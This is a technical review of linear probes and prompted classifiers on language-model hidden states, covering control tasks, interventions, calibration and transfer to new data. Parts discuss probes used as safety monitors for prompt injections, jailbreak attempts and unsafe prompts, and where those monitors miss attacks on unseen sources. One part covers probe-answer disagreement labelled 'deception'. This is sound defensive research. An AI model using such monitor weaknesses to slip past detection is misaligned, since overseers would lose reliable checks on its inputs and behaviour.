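When a probe is more accurate than a model's own answers, researchers often conclude that the model knew the answer but failed to say it. Yuchi and colleagues put this conclusion in their title, *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*. The conclusion rests on three assumptions: that the model, rather than the probe, worked out the answer, that the model uses the information the probe finds, and that the model answers wrongly because it fails to express what it worked out. Any of these can be false even when the probe is accurate.

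In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) sorted requests to an AI assistant into eight classes, according to whether a request needs outside information, needs processing such as arithmetic, and changes anything, as a booking does. Linear probes on four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters got all three properties right for 92.5% to 94.8% of requests. When the same models classified the requests in words, they got 54% to 69% right. But the probes had learned from 1,600 labelled requests, while the prompts contained only the definitions and four examples.

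### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model, to predict which of 45 grammatical tags, such as noun or adjective, each word in a sentence has. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept in all sentences. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so the probe has to memorise them. They define

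selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

| Probe and hidden states | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, ELMo's first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, ELMo's first layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear probe, ELMo's second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Linear probe, untrained layers | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

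The neural network probe is slightly more accurate than the linear one, but it can memorise almost any assignment of tags, so its accuracy is weaker evidence of what ELMo encodes.

However, control accuracy doesn't depend on the probe alone. The same kind of linear probe scored between 65.2% and 75.7% on random tags, presumably because some hidden states make it easier to tell which word is present. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) criticises control tasks for this. Its own probe scored 74.5% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of those compared, although another test had suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. This measure reflects the probe's complexity as well as its accuracy, because a more complicated probe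 needs more bits.

Film reviews need a different control, because words recur but each review normally appears only once. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a control task as random labels assigned to inputs. If every review gets its own random label, even a very powerful probe will score about 50% on new reviews. The shuffled-label check by Yan and colleagues has the same weakness. It can reveal some mistakes in the test procedure, but it can't show whether the probe learned the logic from its labels.

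A more useful control gives the same random label to all texts that share some irrelevant feature, such as the film under review. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* uses a similar control for probes that predict whether copying a hidden state from a step-by-step solution into a run without those steps leads to the right answer. States from early in the solution lead to the right answer more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting the position. The control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label. A second control shuffles the real labels within each position.

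The study measures performance by AUC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. All 50 main probes beat the control with labels shuffled within positions, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they must detect something besides position.

### Untrained networks and text-only classifiers

Another baseline is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, explain why this baseline can be hard to beat. Let z(x) be some property of an input x, and let f(x) be a list of d random features of x. If the features are rich enough and the property is sufficiently smooth, then for any error ε > 0 and a large enough d, there is very probably a matrix W with

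E‖W f(x) − z(x)‖² ≤ ε.

The proposition implies that, with enough random features, some linear probe can recover the property almost perfectly. It does not imply that a few labelled examples are enough to find that probe.

They tested this in a simulation, where a network received 256 random wave functions of two underlying numbers. With about 100 output features, a linear probe could recover both numbers almost perfectly even from an untrained network. To tell networks apart, Kutluozen and colleagues also predicted in the opposite direction. Forward R² is the share of the variance in z that a linear rule predicts from the features, and reverse R² is the share of the variance in the features that a linear rule predicts from z:

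reverse R² = 1 − E‖f − Wz − μ‖² / E‖f − E[f]‖².

Here W and μ are the best-fitting matrix and constant. Two trained networks with 1,024 features both had a forward R² of 1.000. The reverse R² was 0.99 for the one trained with a strong penalty on large weights and 0.78 for the one trained without it. Untrained networks had a reverse R² of about 0.2.

They also trained probes on the features of DINOv3, an image model, to predict the positions of people and animals in drawn scenes. The forward R² was 0.88. An untrained copy scored 0.33 with the same probe settings and 0.66 with a tuned penalty, so the baseline needs as much tuning as the probe it is compared with. The reverse R² was 0.18 for the trained model and 0.02 for the untrained one. None of these experiments used a language model, so it is still unknown how well random features alone would work on film reviews.

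A low reverse R² also doesn't mean that a model doesn't use the property. In the earlier three-dimensional example, the difference between positive and negative reviews accounts for only 0.7% of the variance in the hidden states, but the label-word readout relies on it and is right 93.3% of the time. A hidden state helps to predict any possible next word, so it will contain much besides sentiment.

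For text classification, the baseline that takes the least compute is a classifier that uses only the text. Choo and colleagues trained one on counts of words and letter sequences, using the same 1,600 requests, and its accuracy was 86.0%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the written answers were right 68.0% of the time and the probe 94.0%, so a classifier with no language model can match 18 points of the probe's 26-point lead over the written answers. The other eight points may come from the model's own processing. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probe scored 60.5% and the best text-only classifier 38.6%.

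### Information that the model may not use

Even if the model computed the information, it may not use it. For the final hidden state, it is clear what affects the choice between two label words: only the part along the label-difference vector. In earlier layers, researchers have to intervene, which means changing the hidden state while the model runs. A common intervention removes the part along the probe's direction w, scaled to length one:

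h′ = h − (h · w) w.

Researchers usually take a large drop in accuracy after an intervention as evidence that the model needed the information, and no drop as evidence that it didn't. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that neither conclusion follows. Suppose a hidden state stores the label y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first number. The intervention sets that number to zero, leaving (0, y), from which a new probe can still read the label. The model will fail if its later layers use the first number and succeed if they use the second, but the hidden state still contains the label either way.

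The same thing happened in small networks that Jiang trained on artificial tasks, such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. After one direction was removed, a new probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 cases. On the bracket task, removing the direction reduced the models' accuracy by almost a third, although the information was still there.

A better test keeps removing directions until no linear probe beats guessing, then compares the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing the same number of random directions. Two small pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy in this test, and less than 3% when the directions were random, so they did need the information. But Jiang had fine-tuned both models, and the test can't remove information that only a non-linear probe could read.

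### Measuring a concept and changing it

The best direction for detecting a concept may also be a poor one for changing it. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, separate the two mathematically. They consider pairs of words that differ in only one concept, such as "king" and "queen". If the differences between their un-embedding vectors all point along one direction γ, then h · γ measures the concept, because the log-odds within each pair are proportional to it. A vector v that changes this concept alone must satisfy

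v · γ > 0 and v · γ′ = 0

for the direction γ′ of every other concept that can vary independently.

Suppose the vector for "positive" minus the vector for "negative" is (1, 0.5), and the vector for a French word minus the vector for its English equivalent is (1, 0). Adding (1, 0.5) to the hidden state raises the score of "positive" relative to "negative" by 1.25, but it also raises the score of the French word relative to the English one by 1. Adding (0, 1) raises the score of "positive" relative to "negative" by 0.5 and leaves the difference between the French and English scores unchanged.

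Probes can also mix concepts. Park and colleagues point out that if French texts in the training data were mostly about men, a probe for French might partly detect gender, while the un-embedding direction would not. Lee and colleagues stress that Park and colleagues' theory applies only to the last layer.

The earlier worked example, where positive reviews average (3, 2) and negative ones (2, 0), shows how much a direction's usefulness for detecting sentiment can differ from its usefulness for changing the label-word scores. The last column shows how much the difference between those scores changes when the hidden state moves one unit along each direction.

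| Direction | Accuracy with the best threshold | Change in the score difference |
|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant (0.25, 8) | 97.8% | 0.53 |
| Difference of means (1, 2) | 86.8% | 0.89 |
| Label-difference vector (1, 0.5) | 69.0% | 1.12 |

The better a direction classifies here, the less it changes the model's choice.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, found a similar divergence in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. Steering means adding a vector to the hidden state to change what the model does. They used shrinkage to test a range of directions from a discriminant to the difference of means. To compare the directions fairly, they scaled each vector so that all had the same effect on the model's predictions for unrelated sentences.

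The best probes classified truthfulness and the sentiment of Yelp reviews with an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. The best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best probe direction was, in all three models and in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The best probe direction had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means for truthfulness, but about the same effect for sentiment. The study computed its directions from a formula, so trained logistic probes might behave somewhat differently.

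A failed attempt to steer with a probe's direction is weak evidence that the model ignores the concept. Successful steering doesn't prove that the model uses it either. Jiang cites earlier work in which an intervention changed the output through a normally inactive pathway.

### Why probes and answers disagree

In an early study of the third assumption, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, compared probes with label probabilities on GPT2-XL and GPT-J, models from 2019 and 2021. They used yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), science questions with two possible answers (SciQ) and factual claims (CREAK). The accuracies for GPT-J were:

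| Dataset | Model's answer | Probe | Weighted average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

Liu and colleagues distinguish three kinds of disagreement between a probe and the model's answers. In confabulation, the model's answer is confident and wrong while the probe is uncertain. In heterogeneity, the probe and the model do well on different questions. In "deception", both are confident, but only the probe is right. They put the last term in quotation marks because they don't claim that the models intend to deceive.

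Most disagreements were confabulation or heterogeneity. On BoolQ and SciQ, the model was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse, and confident contradictions were rare. Only CREAK had a significant number of "deception" cases, and the probe also made many errors there. Averaging the two predictions beat the probe alone in four of six cases, so the answers sometimes contained information that the probe missed. Liu and colleagues used only one prompt template per experiment and suspected that better ones existed, especially for CREAK.

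Later work suggests that even confident contradictions can have a simple cause. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen models whether a conclusion follows from a set of premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, but the smallest model answered "YES" to all of them.

| Measure | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
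| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy of label words with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of the label-word score difference | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The smallest model's scores ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones fairly well, but every score difference was above zero, so the model answered "YES" even when the conclusion was invalid. The fitted threshold was 2.93, or a probability of about 95% for "YES" against "NO". Many of these wrong answers would count as "deception" under the definitions of Liu and colleagues, yet moving the threshold alone raised accuracy by 31 points. The near-chance answers on CREAK may have had the same cause, but nobody has tested this.

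The bias towards "YES" also appeared in the version of Qwen3-0.6B without instruction tuning, so training the model to please users didn't create it. Four demonstrations removed the bias and raised accuracy to 81.9%, while contextual correction reached only 55.9%.

Other failures had different causes. The drop at 8 billion parameters happened because 113 replies contained neither "YES" nor "NO". When Villuri and colleagues replaced the label words with arbitrary letters, the 4B model's AUC fell to 0.03 in one arrangement, so it ranked almost every pair of positive and negative examples in the wrong order. Changing the threshold cannot fix this, but swapping the classes assigned to each side of the boundary could.

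### The case for the inference

The strongest reply to these objections is that some probes are too simple to have learned the task by themselves. A centroid rule only averages hidden states, so if it classifies new reviews well after a few examples, the hidden states must already group reviews by sentiment. Hewitt and Liang found that training on fewer sentences made tagging probes more selective, which suggests that real tags take fewer examples to learn than random ones. They also restricted the linear probe to ten dimensions, which raised its selectivity from 26.0 to 33.0 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.2 points.

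*Inside-Out* (2025) tries to keep the probe from learning new facts by training a linear classifier on questions the model already answers correctly. It pairs each right answer with a wrong one sampled from the same model. On other questions, the classifier ranked candidate answers better than the model's token probabilities did, a relative improvement of 40% according to Villuri and colleagues. Because the comparison is about ranking, a misplaced threshold can't explain the gap.

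Villuri and colleagues provide further support. They tested every probe on logical structures it hadn't seen in training, and on Qwen3-0.6B the AUC was at least 0.90 for all 30 structures. Probes trained on prompts without the premises still reached 0.82, because many invalid conclusions sounded implausible on their own. But when the invalid conclusion only swapped the roles of the words in the valid one, the AUC was 0.59 without the premises and 0.92 with them. A linear probe on one hidden state can't easily compare premises with a conclusion, so the model had probably already made that comparison.

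These arguments make the first assumption much more plausible, provided a text-only classifier given the same few examples does clearly worse. They don't show that the model uses the information. A probe that works on one dataset may also fail on others, as the truthfulness probe did when it fell to 54%.

### Evidence for the strong claim

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four criteria for saying that a model's hidden states represent a belief. The representation should be accurate, coherent (it shouldn't rate both a statement and its negation as likely), uniform across subjects, and used by the model. For a classifier, the claim that the model knew the label and failed to say it would need evidence such as this:

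- With the same labelled examples, the probe beats a text-only classifier, an untrained copy of the model, and the label words with a fitted threshold.
- The probe works on new datasets and gives the opposite verdict when an edit reverses a text's meaning.
- Removing everything that linear probes can read about the label harms the model more than removing equally many random directions.
- Changing the information changes the model's answers in the expected direction, with little effect on unrelated text.

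None of the studies described here provides all of this. Better answers to a different prompt would also help, but better answers after reasoning may not. With up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning, Qwen3-0.6B answered 90.2% of the logic questions correctly, about the same as the probe's 89.8% without reasoning. The model may have worked out some of those answers while reasoning, so this doesn't show that it knew them beforehand.

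Villuri and colleagues come closest to isolating knowledge that a model fails to express, although they didn't intervene on the hidden states. In Qwen3-4B, whose threshold was already well placed, the probe was right on about 52 (63%) of the 82 questions the model got wrong. But the probe's overall accuracy was only 95.0%, compared with the model's 93.2%, so it must also have been wrong on about 30 questions the model answered correctly.

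## Deciding whether to rely on a prompted classifier

Someone who only needs to sort reviews should know how often the labels will be wrong and on which texts, but doesn't have to settle what the model has learned. The five checks below help to find these errors, whether the classifier uses the output-head readout, the centroid rule or the linear probe. It makes sense to run them in order, because fixing a failure changes the classifier and therefore the results of later checks.

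### Accuracy for each class

A classifier can have high overall accuracy and still be useless. *Token-based Decision Criteria Are Suboptimal in In-context Learning* includes an extra test on forum posts, 87% of which have the most common of four labels. On four of the six models, the plain readout had a macro F1 of 23.96. With 512 test texts, a classifier would get that score by giving every text the same label if 471 of them had that label. It would be 92% accurate but never use the other three labels. The centroid rule scored between 20 and 30 on the same posts, so fitting a rule to the hidden states hardly helped.

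Recall and precision measure a classifier's errors on each class. Recall is the share of a class's texts that the classifier finds, and precision is the share of texts given a label that belong to it. Testing a rare class requires searching for examples of it, since 200 random texts contain only about four from a class that makes up 2% of the data. Precision depends on how common the class is in real use. Suppose one message in 100 is an urgent complaint, and a classifier finds 80% of these but also flags 5% of the other messages. In 10,000 messages, it flags 80 urgent ones and 495 others, so about 86% of its flags are wrong.

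If recall is near zero for one class, a histogram of the score differences shows whether a new threshold is enough or whether the user needs a different prompt or a fitted rule.

### Spread over wordings and orders

In tests by Zhao and colleagues, reordering the demonstrations drastically changed GPT-3's accuracy, so a result from one prompt is weak evidence of a classifier's accuracy. A reasonable check is to test five to ten wordings with the same meaning and several orders of the demonstrations, then report the average and worst results. The best result is worth reporting only if it holds on texts that weren't used to choose the prompt.

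*Token-based Decision Criteria Are Suboptimal in In-context Learning* reports three tests of this kind on film reviews, using Llama-2-7B and four demonstrations. The researchers tried seven templates that differed in details such as "Sentence" for "Input" or "Sentiment" for "Label". They also varied how many of the four demonstrations were positive, and tried every order of one fixed set of four. In all three tests, the centroid rule's scores stayed high and varied little compared with those of the other methods. The paper plots these results without giving figures, so they support a ranking of the methods but not a specific margin between them. The results also come from one model and one dataset, and none of the seven templates described the task.

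Fitting can make a rule stable because it adjusts for shifts that affect all texts. If a new wording adds the same vector v to every hidden state, centroids fitted with that wording also move by v, and all the distances stay the same. The readout's score difference changes by v · (E_a − E_b) for every text, which may put them all on the same side of the boundary.

Centroids fitted to one prompt can work less well on another, so a user who changes the prompt should refit them. On prompts with four demonstrations, centroids fitted to such prompts beat the plain readout by 37 points on financial news, while centroids fitted to prompts with one demonstration beat it by only 10. On news topics, the gains were 47 and 43 points.

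Wording can matter just as much for written answers. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, asked Llama-3.1-8B to detect prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in an email or other material an AI system processes. The model detected between 11% and 93% of them, depending on which of four versions of the question it was given. But the false alarm rate also rose, from 1.4% to 18.9%, and the version with 93% detection flagged 91% of the harmless emails in one dataset. Much of the difference between the wordings therefore came from a change in the model's threshold for flagging a text.

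If results vary widely across prompt wordings, the first remedy to try is a prompt that states the task and the permitted labels. If the results still vary widely, the user can fit a threshold for each wording or use extra runs to average the label probabilities over several wordings.

### Whether the stated probabilities are right

Confidence calibration matters when a system acts on the probabilities, for example by sending every review below 80% to a person. As a formula, expected calibration error, which LinC lowered in nearly all of its tests, is

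ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) × |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|,

where |B_m| is the number of the n predictions that fall in bin m, acc(B_m) is the share of them that are right, and conf(B_m) is their average stated probability. For 200 reviews, the calculation might look like this:

| Stated probability | Reviews | Average stated | Right | Gap | Share of reviews × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 40 | 62% | 24 (60%) | 2 points | 0.4 |
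| 70–90% | 60 | 80% | 42 (70%) | 10 points | 3.0 |
| 90–100% | 100 | 96% | 82 (82%) | 14 points | 7.0 |

The last column adds up to an error of 10.4 percentage points. This classifier is overconfident, most of all where its probabilities are highest.

A classifier can have a low calibration error without being useful. If about 92% of forum posts had the same label, a classifier that gave every post that label with a stated probability of 92% would have a calibration error of about zero.

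Temperature scaling is the standard remedy for miscalibrated probabilities. It divides all the label logits by a number T, fitted to labelled examples, before the softmax. With two labels, a logit gap of 3 gives the higher one a probability of 95%. Setting T = 2 reduces the gap to 1.5 and the probability to 82%. The order of the labels stays the same, so the classifier still picks the same one.

Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, built a calibrator that needs no fitting to the user's task or model. It treats the demonstrations as a small test set. The model predicts the label of each demonstration from the ones before it, and the prompt contains the right answer. For each position, the calibrator receives five numbers:

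- the highest label probability
- the second-highest label probability
- whether the previous prediction was right
- the probability that the model gave to the previous correct label
- the squared difference between that probability and one

A small transformer with 0.61 million parameters uses this sequence to estimate the probability that the final prediction is right. The method then rescales the label logits so that the top label has this probability.

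Dhar and his co-authors trained the calibrator on three open-weight models and ten datasets, then tested it on other models and other datasets. With randomly chosen demonstrations, the average calibration errors, in percentage points, were:

| Model | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Universal calibrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 25.7 | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 20.9 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.2 | 7.3 | 4.9 |
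| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.2 | 6.7 | 4.5 |

The study uses a smoothed version of the measure without fixed bins. The temperature column shows the better of two versions, both fitted to the demonstrations in the prompt. The calibrator can work with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a closed Google model from 2025, because it needs only label probabilities. The Gemini test covered four datasets, and the tests of open models covered eight.

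Most of the improvement comes from using the demonstrations as a test set, which temperature scaling also does. A calibrator that received only the model's confidence and whether its answer was correct did almost as well as the full version, with an error of 5.47 against 5.41. But on one dataset of product reviews, where Qwen3.5-9B was already well calibrated, the calibrator raised its error from 4.9 to 5.4. On a test of when to call an external tool, Phi-4-mini's error was still 13.1 after correction.

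Adding demonstrations usually raised accuracy but didn't reliably improve the uncorrected probabilities. Jang and colleagues' score correction, which is meant to make the labels fairer, raised Phi-4-mini's average error from 25.7 to 27.8. The probabilities should therefore be checked separately after any such correction.

### Agreement between rules

When two rules label the same texts, the labels on which they disagree are worth checking. Suppose a readout is right on 850 of 1,000 reviews and a probe is right on 900. They agree on 850 reviews and are both right on 800 of those, so the labels they agree on are 94% accurate. If there are only two possible labels, exactly one of the rules is right on each of the other 150 reviews. If a person labels those 150 correctly, overall accuracy rises to 95%.

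Disagreement is also useful on new texts, because measuring it takes no labels. Whenever two rules disagree, at least one is wrong, so the share of disagreements can't exceed the sum of their error rates. Rules with error rates of 15% and 10% can disagree on at most 25% of texts. If they disagree on 35% of this month's reviews, at least one has become less accurate, which is a reason to label a fresh sample.

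Agreement between two rules is weaker evidence when both use the same hidden state. If a sarcastic review produces a hidden state typical of praise, both rules will probably label it positive. A classifier that uses a different model or only the words of the text is a more independent check.

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) fitted probes to the hidden states of Llama-3.3-70B to find conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. They sent the texts with probe scores closest to the middle to a second classifier and averaged the two scores. For the same amount of computing, this worked better than either classifier alone. Even a second classifier weaker than the probe helped, which suggests that the two made different errors.

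### Texts from a new source

Random splits put texts from the same source into both the training and the test set, so they can't show how a fitted rule will do elsewhere. Fomin measured the difference with 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, some harmless and some malicious. One test mixed all the datasets before splitting them. The other trained the probe without one dataset, tested it on that dataset, and repeated this for each. The AUCs were:

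| Model | Mixed datasets | Unseen dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |

Many of these datasets are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a probe can do well in the mixed test by recognising which dataset a prompt comes from. A separate classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from Llama's hidden states 89% of the time. The probe's accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on one dataset but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, such as giving some training examples more weight, and none closed the gap.

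*False Sense of Security* (2025) found that probes for malicious prompts relied on trigger words and typical phrasing, and that simple word counts worked equally well on data similar to their training data. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) reports the same problem outside safety, in probes that grade language learners' proficiency from their texts. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) points to a possible cause. The direction from the average hidden state of correct answers to that of made-up ones differed between datasets, with a cosine of about 0.12, which means the directions were nearly perpendicular.

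Centroids have the same weakness. *Token-based Decision Criteria Are Suboptimal in In-context Learning* fitted centroids on each of four sentiment datasets and applied them to the other three, using OPT-2.7B with four demonstrations. All four datasets used the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative". On the dataset they were fitted on, the centroids beat the uncorrected readout by 12 to 39 points of macro F1. Between restaurant and laptop reviews, they still beat it by 29 points in one direction and 21 in the other. In the other ten combinations, which involved financial news or tweets, the difference ranged from −4 to +10 points and averaged +5.

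The paper presents this as further evidence against label words, because their fixed vectors can't fit hidden states that differ so much between datasets. But it is at least as strong evidence against reusing centroids. In the paper's main test of this model, with eight demonstrations, batch correction gained an average of 7 points across ten datasets without using any labels. A centroid rule built from the wrong dataset may therefore do no better than label-word scores corrected this way.

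### Which fitted rule holds up better

Sim and Park (2026), in *Geometry-Lite*, compared centroids with fitted linear boundaries for telling unsafe prompts from safe ones. They used seven benchmarks and nine models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They computed each rule's score at every layer, summarised the scores in 13 numbers and combined these with a logistic regression. In one set of tests, they trained on six benchmarks and tested on the seventh. They chose three benchmarks in advance as hard because these contain messages from real users or labels assigned by people.

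| Rule | Familiar benchmarks, AUC | Unseen benchmark, AUC | Unseen hard benchmark, AUC | Unseen hard benchmark, detection at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centroid | 0.883 | 0.874 | 0.837 | 37.5% |
| Linear boundary | 0.950 | 0.882 | 0.825 | 33.8% |

The linear boundary was clearly better than the centroid rule on familiar benchmarks, but only slightly better on unseen ones and worse on the hard ones. On the training data for the hard tests, it put the class averages 2.8 standard deviations apart, compared with 1.0 for the centroid rule. On the unseen hard benchmarks, both distances were a little below 1.0, so most of the linear boundary's extra separation was specific to the sources it had learned from.

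The centroid rule's lead on hard data is only 0.012, too little to make it the automatic choice. But a probe's large lead on familiar texts is weak evidence that it will do better on new ones. If the probe and the centroid rule score about the same on familiar texts, the centroid rule is the safer choice for texts from other sources.

The threshold can fail on new data even when the ranking remains accurate. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) fitted probes to XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words, such as "kill" in the safe prompt "How can I kill a Python process?" The new data came from OR-Bench, which contains toxic prompts and harmless ones that sound dangerous.

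| Model | AUC on XSTest | AUC on OR-Bench | Harmless OR-Bench prompts flagged | Toxic OR-Bench prompts found with an XSTest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 29% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 35% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 42% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 29% | 34% |

The flagged share uses the probe's default threshold, a probability of 50%. For the last column, Tsatsos set the threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest. On OR-Bench, that threshold caught at most 34% of the toxic prompts, because they received lower scores. A text-only classifier had an AUC of 0.640 on OR-Bench, just 0.03 below Llama's probe. Anyone who moves a probe to a new source should at least refit the threshold there and compare the probe with a text-only classifier.

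### Prompts and probes on the same new texts

A prompt with no demonstrations doesn't depend on a training dataset, so it might be safer on new texts. Fomin's results allow a comparison between prompting Llama-3.1-8B and training a probe on it. The probe learned from the other datasets, and at a threshold of 0.9 it gave about as many false alarms as the prompt did.

| Texts | Prompted Llama: flagged | Probe: flagged |
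|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmful requests | 85.8% | 64.7% |
| Attempts to get round a model's safety training | 60.0% | 59.5% |
| Instructions hidden in emails and documents | 7.1% | 53.1% |
| Instructions hidden in the results of software tools | 21.5% | 91.5% |
| Attempts to extract hidden information | 31.8% | 68.7% |
| Harmless prompts | 4.4% | 3.7% |

The prompt did better than the probe on plainly harmful requests, which are easy to describe in a question, but far worse on hidden instructions. A better question raised the prompt's detection rate for instructions in emails and documents to 46% at 3.5% false alarms, compared with the probe's 68%. Fomin notes that each version of the question allows only one balance between detection and false alarms. This is true when the model writes its answer, but its label-word scores, which the study didn't test, would allow any threshold.

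McKenzie and colleagues found the opposite with a larger model. Their prompted classifiers compared the probabilities of two continuations, one calling the text high-stakes and the other low-stakes, which is close to a label-word readout. They trained the probes on conversations written by GPT-4o and tested both methods on texts from six other sources. Prompting Llama-3.3-70B ranked the texts better than a probe on the same model's hidden states. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe detected 43% of the high-stakes conversations and the best language-model classifier detected 55%. If one conversation in 100 were high-stakes, about 70% of the probe's alarms and about 64% of the language-model classifier's would be false.

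The probe was at a disadvantage here because it used hidden states from ordinary conversations, without a question about stakes. But it needs only about a millionth of the computing of a separate large model, because the monitored model computes those hidden states anyway. This saving doesn't apply to someone who runs a model only to classify texts.

Adding a request to classify can improve the probe too. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, appended a short request to classify the message before recording the hidden state, and tested the probes on unseen datasets. The AUC rose by 3.8 points on Llama-3.1-8B, 3.2 on Gemma-4-12B and 0.6 on Qwen3.5-9B. With the meaningless labels "A" and "B" in place of "malicious" and "benign", the gains were 3.6, 2.7 and 1.2, so the request to classify mattered more than the criterion. Part of the gain came from adding any text at all, but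 requests to classify still beat a request to read carefully in 38 of 52 comparisons.

Adding a few labelled texts from the new source helps more reliably than using a more sophisticated rule. McKenzie and colleagues found that adding 32 such texts to the probe's training data clearly improved its performance. With more, the probe outperformed the prompted Llama-3.3-70B. Keeping the GPT-4o conversations in the training data still helped when 256 real examples were available.

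### Choosing by situation

Without labels, the best choice is usually written answers or label-word scores from the strongest model available, with a prompt that states the task. Batch correction is reasonable if the classes are about equally common. The user can still measure how much the answers vary with the prompt's wording and what share of texts receives each label. Neither figure measures accuracy, since a model that answers "yes" to everything is perfectly consistent. Labelling even 50 texts is therefore more useful than further work on the prompt.

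A user with a few dozen labeled texts can first use them to test the prompt. If the errors mostly favor one label, fitting a threshold may be enough. Otherwise, the centroid rule, tested by cross-validation, is a sensible next step. The user could also have a strong model write more training examples, as McKenzie and colleagues did, and keep the real texts for adjustment and testing.

With thousands of labels, a linear probe, a discriminant with shrinkage or fine-tuning becomes practical, and fine-tuning may do best. The main danger then is a test that is too easy. If the labels come from several shops, years or websites, a better test is to hold out each source from training in turn and test on it, as Fomin did. A probe that does well only on familiar sources may still be the right choice if all future texts will come from those sources.

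A user with no access to hidden states can still run most of the checks. If the interface returns token scores, a threshold, LinC or the universal calibrator can improve the result. If it returns only text, the user can run the same prompt repeatedly and use the share of answers that give each label in place of the probabilities. The universal calibrator still worked well on Phi-4-mini with estimates from 20 samples, but it also needs estimates for the demonstrations, so the number of runs grows quickly. Fomin suggests running a smaller open-weight model alongside the closed one to supply hidden states for a probe, or using a probe as the teacher for a classifier that uses only text.

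Prompts suit labels that change often, because adding a category takes one more line of text. The centroid rule is the easiest fitted rule to update, since a new class needs only its own average. If the prompt lists the permitted labels, however, adding one changes every hidden state, and all the centroids need recomputing. When the meaning of an existing label changes, someone has to relabel its old examples, whichever rule uses them.

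### Models that reason before answering

Most of these measurements come from models that answered immediately. Many current models write out their reasoning first, so label-word scores at the last prompt token are taken before most of the computation and may predict the final answer poorly. In the logic test by Villuri and colleagues, reasoning removed most of Qwen3-0.6B's errors, so the bias in its immediate answers was a poor indicator of how well it could do with reasoning.

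With an open-weight model, a user can let the reasoning finish, add a phrase such as "my answer is:" and apply any of the rules at that point. By then the text usually contains a conclusion, so a high label-word probability may only show that the model will repeat it. Dhar and colleagues scored the labels without any reasoning, so their calibration results for the open models above don't show whether this happens. Repeating the whole run and counting the answers avoids the problem but takes more compute. It is also the only way to get probabilities from models such as GPT-6 Astra, whose interface returns no token scores.

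The closest evidence on fitted rules comes from Tsatsos, who applied probes from four base models unchanged to reasoning models that DeepSeek had made from them by further training. This training had turned the direction between the average safe and unsafe prompt by 30 to 35 degrees, but the AUC changed by at most 0.011 on XSTest and by between −0.015 and +0.042 on OR-Bench. The default threshold did less well, and the probes now flagged 38% to 68% of the harmless prompts that sound dangerous. A probe can therefore still separate safe from unsafe prompts after this kind of retraining, but these probes used only the user's prompt, so we don't know how well one would work on the reasoning itself.

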